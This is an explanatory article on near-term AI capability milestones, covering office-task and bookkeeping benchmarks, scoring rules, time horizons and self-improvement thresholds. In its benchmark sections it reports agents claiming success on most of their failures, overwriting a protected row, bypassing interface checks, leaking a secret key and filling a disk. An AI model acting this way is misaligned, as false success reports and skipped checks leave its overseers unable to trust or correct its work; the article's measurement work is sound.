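# Near-term AI capability milestones: computer work, long tasks, agent creation, robotic laboratories and recursive self-improvement

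## What a capability milestone is and how one is recognised

A capability milestone is a stated ability, with a threshold, that an AI system either has or lacks at a given date. Forecasters use milestones to put dates on progress, and AI companies write them into their safety rules, which require extra precautions when a model crosses a threshold. By December 2026, AI systems partly had five such abilities, and they could fully have them before the end of 2031: handling any ordinary computer task, finishing long projects alone, creating other agents cheaply, running a robotic laboratory, and developing the next generation of AI.

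"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), as OpenAI defines it, is too vague to serve as a milestone. The company's charter reserves the term for systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that later observers might date the arrival of AGI to that release, though Business Standard pointed out that the company did not make the claim in its launch materials. The charter's definition can't settle the matter because it leaves out details that a milestone has to specify, including what share of work counts as "most", how often the system must succeed and how much it may cost.

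### An agent and its invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper has to reconcile a month's invoices by checking that every supplier's bill matches a payment and a ledger entry, and explaining each difference. Firms have long automated parts of this work with spreadsheet macros, programs that read scanned vouchers and programs that post entries by fixed rules. But according to *AccountAgent* (2026), the last steps of closing the books proved hard to automate fully. Fixed rules are of little use when a supplier sends one bill for two orders and the credit note arrives in somebody's email.

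An agent is an AI model that uses tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal someone has set. For example, an agent told to reconcile invoices lists the files, opens the ledger, runs a comparison, finds that one payment is $400 short, searches the mail for a reason, and continues until it can write up the result. The model alone only takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, turns that text into actions. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents, which the model uses to choose its next step.

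In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in a plain harness of this kind. It provided 91 tools, including spreadsheets, mail and accounting software, and allowed at most 500 steps and 5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text companies use to measure and price what a model reads and writes). A run ended when the model sent a message that didn't call a tool.

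The harness can greatly affect a model's score. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, under the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent under another that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The effect was much smaller in bookkeeping, where scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points when Benchek and colleagues replaced their plain harness with one modelled on a real accounting company's. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and one cannot know beforehand how much each contributes.

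That second accounting harness also allowed subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. The lead agent in the invoice example might have one subagent read the supplier contracts and another read the bank statements while it works on the ledger. The harness let subagents read in parallel but allowed only one change to the files at a time, so that agents could not overwrite each other's work. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 started an average of 4.9 subagents per task, but this did not improve its score.

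APEX-Accounting is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, and for each task accounting experts wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 14 on average. Another AI model marks the answers, and its marks matched those of the majority of human experts on 97.1 per cent of 1,687 criteria. In one published task the agent had to check how a firm had booked the costs it advances to its clients. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, made 41 tool calls, caught a $2,950 labelling mistake and found that the ledger balanced. It missed the error around which the experts had built the task, which was that the firm had expensed $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees it should have capitalized. Its answer was wrong but fairly confident, and met 11 of the 24 criteria.

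### The parts of a milestone

The claim "AI can reconcile invoices" is too vague to date. A usable milestone specifies the task, the success rate, the human help allowed, a cost limit and the conditions. For example, an agent given a month's files from an unfamiliar mid-sized company must explain every difference correctly in 95 months out of 100, without asking for help, spending more than $50 a month or altering the original records. Changing any one of these requirements changes when the milestone is reached, sometimes by years.

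Whether an agent has reached a milestone depends on how success is measured. When Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026, three models already met at least half of the experts' criteria on average, led by Claude Fable 5 at 56.4 per cent. No model was close to getting half of the tasks entirely right. With eight attempts at each task, the best result was 21.5 per cent of tasks when one success was enough, and 2.6 per cent when all eight attempts had to succeed.

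Part of that gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time follows from simple probability. An agent that solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, and all eight times with probability *p*⁸. At *p* = 0.5, these probabilities are 99.6 per cent and 0.4 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of eight successful months in a row, the agent needs a success rate of about 98.7 per cent on each month. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula does not reproduce the benchmark's figures, but it does explain why an agent that can do a task may still be far too unreliable to be left to do it.

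The cost limit matters just as much. With a budget of $1 per task, none of the five models in the cost experiment met half of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 came nearest with 47.2 per cent, while Claude Fable 5, whose high price left it very few tokens, got 11.8 per cent. With $50, Fable 5 reached 55.2 per cent. The milestone of meeting half the criteria was therefore reached at $50 per task but not at $1, with the same models in the same month. Falling prices also bring a cost-limited milestone nearer, even if the models do not improve. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its launch in June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Its successor costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

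Human help is harder to define because it comes in many degrees. If an accountant may steer the work and check all of it, AI was useful in closing the books well before 2026. Murray (2025) reports a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster, but the study measured accountants using a tool, not AI working alone. Benchek and colleagues instead excluded every task that needs a person in the loop. They acknowledge that this leaves out something real staff do constantly, which is deciding when to ask a question and when to proceed on an assumption. A milestone that forbids all questions may therefore demand more than an office demands of its own bookkeeper, who can ask for help, but it also doesn't test whether the AI knows when to ask.

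A milestone also needs conditions, and a loose definition does the most harm when it leaves these vague. For example, an agent could make the ledger agree with the invoices by editing the ledger. *OfficeTown* (2026) rules this out in its reconciliation case by requiring the agent to leave the supplied originals unchanged, explain the differences it cannot resolve and identify the evidence still missing. Accounting also involves policy choices on which two competent people may differ. *FinBalance* (2026) fixes the accounts, policies and tax assumptions in advance, so that each bundle of documents (some of them plausible distractors) has one correct ledger. This makes scoring straightforward, but few real offices state their policies and assumptions so explicitly.

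Benchmark scores also depend on how the tasks were chosen. APEX-Accounting kept tasks on which three earlier models had scored low, so its percentages measure performance on difficult bookkeeping. An agent would presumably do better on a typical month's bookkeeping.

### From a demonstration to wide use

Claims about what AI "can do" run together four stages:

- **Done once in a demonstration.** Somebody has seen a system do it, under conditions of the demonstrator's choosing.
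- **Done reliably.** The system does it at a stated success rate, on cases that nobody picked for it.
- **Offered as a product.** Customers can obtain it, perhaps with restrictions.
- **Widely used.** A large share of the people or firms with such work to do have handed it over.

In November 2026 an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Mediasat reported that the model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface. This is a remarkable demonstration, but a single run doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat it.

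The stages need not come in order. A company may sell a function before it is reliable and count on customers to check the output. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes business agents that match payments, including partial ones, with invoices and credit notes, but listing a function doesn't show how often the matches are right. Companies also restrict access to abilities their models already have. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 but at first let only a group of cybersecurity defenders use it, as Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reported. Other paying customers waited two weeks. Sometimes a product does less than its underlying model can. Claude's personal finance feature can read a user's linked bank accounts but has no option to move money, according to MacRumors.

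How much people use AI models is only loosely related to what the models can do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models, per active business user, grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. It also compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing, and found that use tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks. The correlation was only 0.34, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. These are one company's figures about its own customers, and they cover use for any purpose, so they cannot show how many firms have handed over a whole task.

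A capability milestone is reached at the second stage, when a system performs reliably. Demonstrations come too early to show that it does, and sales figures depend on price, law, habit and trust as well as ability.

### Indicators and resolution criteria

Evidence that the invoice milestone has been reached will usually come from several indicators. An indicator is an observation that makes it more likely that a milestone has been reached or soon will be. Examples are a rising score on hard reconciliation tasks, or a firm that stops checking its agent's work and finds no more errors at the annual audit than before. No single indicator is conclusive, since the firm, for instance, may have simple accounts or a careless auditor.

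A forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. A criterion for reconciling invoices might require that, by 31 December 2031, an independent evaluator publishes a test in which one agent fully solves at least 90 per cent of unseen reconciliation tasks in all of eight attempts, at no more than $50 an attempt. Anyone can apply that rule, but it is only a proxy for the ability. An agent might have the ability for a year before anybody pays for the test, or it might pass after training on very similar tasks and then fail in a real office.

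It also matters who applies the rule. OpenAI sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and in November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to receive that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company widened its monitoring as a result, whereas most milestones have no consequences. But the company that made the model also wrote the threshold and gave the rating.

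### The five milestones

The window runs for five years, from December 2026 to 31 December 2031.

| Milestone | What AI systems can do once they have reached it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computer work | An agent completes any task that an office worker does at a computer, with the same programs and files and about as dependably. |
| Long tasks | An agent takes a project that would occupy a skilled person for weeks from instruction to finished result without help. |
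| Cheap agent creation | An agent sets up and directs other agents suited to a goal, at a small fraction of the cost of human labour for the same work. |
| Control of a robotic laboratory | An AI system chooses experiments, directs the machines that carry them out and uses the results to choose the next ones. |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones (authors differ on how much human involvement the term allows). |

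These milestones belong together because the first three (computer work, long tasks and agent creation) each supply something that recursive self-improvement needs. AI research is largely computer work, in which people write code, start training runs, read the logs and change the code. Much of it also takes a long time, since a single experiment may run for days. This is why there is interest in a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Agent creation multiplies what a single agent can do, but it also multiplies errors. If a project has 20 parts, each goes right 95 per cent of the time and nobody catches the failures, the whole project goes right about 36 per cent of the time. Reliability on small tasks therefore limits both long projects and large teams of agents, unless the agents learn to find and repair their own mistakes.

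Laboratory control extends AI's work from the computer to the physical world. Many of the benefits people hope for from AI, especially in medicine and materials, require someone or something to mix, heat and measure. Anthropic makes the same point in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which says that faster laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. Progress on computer tasks may not carry over to the laboratory, where physical processes also limit the pace of work. Cells, for example, grow no faster when an AI system runs the experiment.

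In late 2026 the newest models could do some of the work in most of these areas. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. All three do professional work on a computer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents or more. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reproduces a post in which Google DeepMind says that Carbon can also work for days. A preview feature for Carbon turns one prompt into a team of agents. Fable 5.2 can steer robot arms through simple jobs such as unscrewing a bottle cap, which is far simpler than running a laboratory. Most of these claims come from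 the companies that make the models. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

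## Competence at ordinary computer tasks

The first milestone requires an agent to handle any office task through the screens and programs a worker uses, about as reliably as the worker does. In late 2026, agents were close to this on errands of a few minutes, and the best completed about nine in ten. On workflows that take a person an hour or more, agents usually did much of the job, but the best system on one public list finished only about a third without a mistake.

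Operating an interface and producing professional work are different skills. An agent preparing a budget presentation may find the right menu, paste the chart in the right place and save the file in the right folder, but still produce slides that are not good enough to show a client. Another agent may write an excellent report from a folder of files and then fail to upload it to an old company portal. The milestone requires both skills, but most tests measure mainly one.

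### How an agent operates a computer

A computer-using agent has the mouse, keyboard and screen of an ordinary machine among its tools. It works in the same kind of loop as the invoice agent, but the results come back as pictures of the screen, much as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. It may add the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen, which operating systems maintain for screen-reading software.
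2. The model works out how far the task has got and chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a date.
3. The harness carries out the click or keystroke.
4. After a short pause the harness takes a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the action had the intended effect.
5. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished, the software crashes or the agent runs out of steps.

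In *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab and its collaborators (2026) reviewed recorded runs of several agents on long office workflows. The agents handled individual actions well, and most errors came from looking, remembering and checking between actions. In one task, a travel website shows a moving promotional pop-up that a person can close easily. The agent locates the close button correctly in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the harness clicks.

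In another task, the agent must enter approved purchases in a workbook while messages in the team chat change the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval. Agents also lost exact amounts and attachments they had found hundreds of steps earlier. They did little to catch such errors, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7 per cent of every model's activity.

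Many agents also bypass the graphical interface, using a command line to change files or query a website's server directly, which is often faster. Code, files and direct requests made up 78 per cent of GPT-5.5's activity. For Opus 4.7 they made up about 37 per cent, and the visible interface accounted for a similar share. Whether such shortcuts count towards the milestone depends on what the office would allow. It would probably accept a script that renames 500 files, but it might object to a direct edit that skips the checks a form enforces. In 216 runs by these two models, the agents bypassed the interface that a user would see in about a third of the tasks.

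### Short errands and long workflows

The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group, first released in 2024. Each task consists of an instruction, a saved state of a virtual computer with files and windows open, and a script that checks the machine after the agent stops. The script checks only the final state, so an agent isn't penalised for reaching the right result by an unusual route. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 361 tasks. About 8 per cent of them are deliberately impossible, and the correct response to these is to report that the program can't do what the user wants.

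Even such short tasks proved hard to write well. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it, still received reports of about 300 problems, and then produced a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduced official results in August that showed the top system completing 90.2 per cent of tasks and Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0 per cent. However, the median task in the original OSWorld takes a person only about two minutes, and most of its tasks involve a single program.

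OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, replaces these errands with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, use an old reimbursement portal, match receipts in the mailbox with bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent should ask the user about one inconsistency in the evidence. The benchmark includes 31 imitation web services, among them a mail system and a bank, and a simulated user who answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

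A small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation, wrote about 90 per cent of the tasks. The workflows therefore carefully imitate professional work but are not a sample of actual office work. Scripts check the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An AI judge scores qualities such as the tone of an email, which make up about 12 per cent of the total score.

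The human baseline measures how long people took to do the tasks. Two annotators completed each task from start to finish, and the makers removed tasks that stayed infeasible or ambiguous. This shows that a person can do the tasks, but not how often an ordinary office worker would meet every checkpoint on the first attempt. Without that rate, one can't say that an agent is as reliable as a worker.

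In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 per cent. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, and none of the plotted models finished any workflow that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that a person can do in under half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were also easy for the agents.

### Partial credit and whole tasks

A benchmark with many checkpoints per task allows two scoring rules, and the choice between them can turn a poor result into an impressive one. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out for OSWorld 2.0. If *sᵢ* is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, then

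partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N*

whole-task score = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

Suppose a manager asks an agent to register a new supplier, and the task has ten steps of equal weight. The agent must find the supplier's email, download the attached form, create a record in the accounts program, enter the company's name, address, tax number, payment terms and bank account, file the form and send a confirmation. It gets nine steps right but swaps two digits of the bank account. Its partial score is 90 per cent and its whole-task score is zero. If the agent made one such mistake in each of a hundred similar tasks, its average partial score would still be 90 per cent and its whole-task score would still be zero. An agent that completed 20 of the hundred tasks and did nothing on the rest would score 20 per cent on both measures.

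Partial credit is useful to developers because it shows progress long before an agent can finish any task. It is a poor guide for the manager because the wrong digit lowers the score by only a tenth, even though it determines whether the supplier gets paid. Somebody also has to check all ten steps to find the error.

Opus 4.8's 20.6 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 72.6 per cent that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The June figure for Opus is a whole-task score, while the Astra figure is a partial score and is labelled as one in OpenAI's own table. Business Standard omitted that label when it reported the number as a measure of how well a model can operate a computer. A whole-task score can be equal to the partial score from the same run or anywhere below it, so the 72.6 per cent shows only that Astra completed at most that share of the tasks.

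The tasks differed as well. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 workflows in the June release, while OpenAI used only the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 such tasks. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a tracker of published scores, the August release also changed tasks and grading.

Progress looks more modest when scores are compared under the same scoring rule. Opus 4.8's partial-credit score in June was 54.8 per cent, which implies it earned on average about 43 per cent of the credit on tasks it failed to complete. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 72.6 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 70.2 per cent and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 65.7 per cent. The highest whole-task score on Steel.dev's list is 32.0 per cent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, though the list mixes results from different releases and step limits.

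Later scores are also hard to compare. In November Anthropic published partial scores on the offline part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5. Astra gained almost seven points even though the model was the same, so part of the apparent progress between the two tables comes from the new benchmark version or the set-up. Fable 5.2 scored high enough that it may well complete more than a third of the workflows, but the partial score alone can't confirm this.

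### Tests of the finished work

OSWorld mainly measures whether an agent can get through the programs. Other tests measure whether anyone would want the result.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional tasks, which is based on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, in fields such as finance and health care. Experts compare the model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent of these comparisons, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. The test measures the quality of the finished work but doesn't show whether the model could have collected the material from a company's own systems.

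OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is hard to interpret without the starting score, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work that involves several programs and has to follow company policy. It comes from Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting other companies' programs. The agent sends commands through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which programs exchange data. It never sees a screen, so the test doesn't cover the skill with on-screen interfaces that OSWorld measures.

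In an example task from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent must mark a closed deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name. The spreadsheet lists both an old exchange rate and the current one, the rule about whom to notify is in an email, and an urgent complaint is filed under the customer's parent company. The agent must pass all six of a program's checks, three of which confirm that it did not write to the wrong teams.

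On 21 April 2026 the best score was 9.9 per cent, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* (2026). By November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 41.4 per cent. These three scores appear in Anthropic's table, but they probably come from Zapier's own runs on its private tasks, since both companies report 31.4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, now leads in four of the six business functions on Zapier's page. The best scores by function range from 43 per cent in human resources to 68 per cent in marketing and operations.

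AutomationBench scores also depend on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave credit for each objective the agent met without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6 per cent by this method, compared with 17.4 per cent by the strict method in OpenAI's table.

Whether an agent reports its failures may matter more than how often it fails. In an analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that they claimed success in between 72 and 91 per cent of their failures, depending on the model. An office can plan for an agent that fails half the time if it admits its failures, but someone has to check all its work if it reports success either way.

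*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closest to testing whether a customer would pay for an AI agent's work. It uses 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and web applications. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

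The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects at the launch in October 2025. About eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its drafts. In one failed project, GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and untextured.

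In November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the 20.8 per cent it reported for GPT-6 Astra. This is the developer's own figure, and the score depends heavily on who judged the projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3 per cent. This was partly because a judge has to open the 3D file to spot a fake like the bathroom picture. Anthropic's figure of 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1 is close to what human judges gave Fable 5, which suggests that Anthropic did not use such a lenient judge. Even so, the 41.3 per cent will not be strong evidence until the benchmark's owners confirm it.

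| Test | What the agent works with | What counts | A recent result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Screens and programs | Right final state, short task | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) | OSWorld's makers, copied by Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Screens and programs | Every checkpoint of a long task | 32.0% (Muse Spark 1.3) | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Screens and programs | Share of checkpoints | 89.3% (Fable 5.2) | Anthropic |
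| AutomationBench | APIs | Every check on the final data | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Anthropic, probably from Zapier |
| GDPval | Files and instructions | Experts rate it as good as a professional's or better | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | A full desktop | A client would accept it | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | Anthropic |

### Unfamiliar software, absent colleagues and costly mistakes

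The milestone covers *any* ordinary task, and the difficulty lies in tasks that tests represent poorly, such as using an office program that few people elsewhere use. Agents can find the right controls on the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill in professional software. Knowing what the controls are for is harder. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents read the dimensions of a bracket from an engineering drawing and built a plausible part in FreeCAD, a design program, but its geometry was wrong. A new employee would also struggle with FreeCAD at first but would remember what they learned, whereas an agent starts afresh each time unless its harness keeps notes.

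Some tasks can't go ahead without information that only a colleague has. AutomationBench doesn't let agents ask questions. In OSWorld 2.0, six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent will ask. In an application for a visa document, the weaker agents submitted incomplete papers instead of requesting the missing financial evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at asking for information, and that it can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply and wait before a consequential decision. But simulated users answer at once from facts the testers supplied, while office workers have to deal with colleagues who may reply days later, misremember a figure or pass the question to someone else.

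Rare mistakes are even harder to assess, because they barely change an average score. During the OSWorld 2.0 runs, one agent published a project's files with a secret access key inside. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 megabytes left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled it. OpenAI reports that on computer tasks it chose because they provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Failures are presumably rarer on ordinary work, but this test does not measure how much rarer.

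A benchmark of a hundred tasks is also too small to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each task, the probability that it makes none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it makes none, the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. An agent that makes no serious errors in 108 tasks could therefore still make them in nearly 3 per cent of tasks. At that rate, an office that makes 2,000 payments a month would get more than 50 of them seriously wrong. To show a rate below one in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious error.

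### Indicators that the milestone is met

Another rise in a partial score would say little about whether agents have reached the milestone. The following observations would say much more, especially if several came together:

- An independent evaluator gives agents and experienced office workers the same unseen workflows, and the agents complete at least as many whole tasks at the first attempt, including those that take half a day.
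- The result holds for programs that appeared after the model's training, when the agent has only the manual and the help that a new employee would get.
- Agents ask when a missing fact would change the outcome, and when they report that a task is finished, they are right about as often as the workers are.
- Over several thousand ordinary tasks, agents cause no more serious harm, such as misdirected payments or leaked files, than the workers do.
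- Firms in different industries give agents ordinary staff accounts and check their work no more often than they check an employee's, and audits a year later find no increase in errors.

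## How long a task an AI agent can finish alone

The second milestone requires an agent to finish, without help, a project that would take a skilled person weeks. One precise version sets the project's length at a working month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), and requires an 80 per cent success rate. Measurements from 2026 fall well short of this. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and an 80 per cent chance on tasks that take 3 hours 6 minutes. On real research work inside OpenAI, agents probably reach 80 per cent only on tasks of less than half an hour.

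These lengths are called time horizons, and they are measured by how long a skilled person would take to do the work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents can often do each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together, so the length of a job is a useful measure of its difficulty.

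A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The eight days that Claude Fable 5.2 spent on its prototype operating system don't give it an eight-day horizon. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

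### From human hours to a curve

METR arrives at a horizon in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.
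2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. (The original study used about eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) A program scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

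If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is large, the agent succeeds at nearly every task shorter than *h* and fails at nearly every longer one, while a small *b* means that success declines slowly over a wide range of lengths. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

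Claude Opus 4.5 had a very flat curve on METR's original set of tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon was 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives as "4 hours and 50 minutes" when introducing the measure. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.59. For the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its tasks had to be less than a tenth as long as those it could finish half the time. The same curve puts its 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds, which is hardly believable for a model that could write working programs.

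The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model in 2025. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success is then

*p*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and its 80 per cent horizon is always about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 that METR found. The two models also disagree about long tasks. Ord's gives Opus 4.5 a 20 per cent chance at about 11 hours, while METR's curve doesn't fall that low until about 52.

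The difference matters for long projects because Ord's model treats a task as a chain of independent steps. If a 289-minute task is split in half, his formula gives each half a 71 per cent chance of success, and so the whole task 50 per cent. METR's curve gives each half 60 per cent, so two independent halves would both succeed only 36 per cent of the time. METR's tasks therefore can't just be longer and shorter chains of the same kind of step. More likely, some tasks suit a model and others don't, whatever their length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a flatter curve than any constant risk of failure per minute would.

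Part of the flatness also comes from the method. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the horizons at 20, 50 and 80 per cent aren't independent estimates. When a model starts to solve more of the longest tasks, the curve tilts, and the 80 per cent horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short ones. Something similar may have happened in late 2025, when the 80 per cent horizon stayed between 27 and 32 minutes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Opus 4.5 while the 50 per cent horizon jumped.

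### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 and generally raised the 80 per cent horizons slightly.

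All the figures in the following table date from after the correction. The figures for the first three models are rounded and come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026). The figures for the next three come from METR's data file, as reported in October in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

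| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 min (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 min (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 min (27 to 170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026, when METR tested it | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

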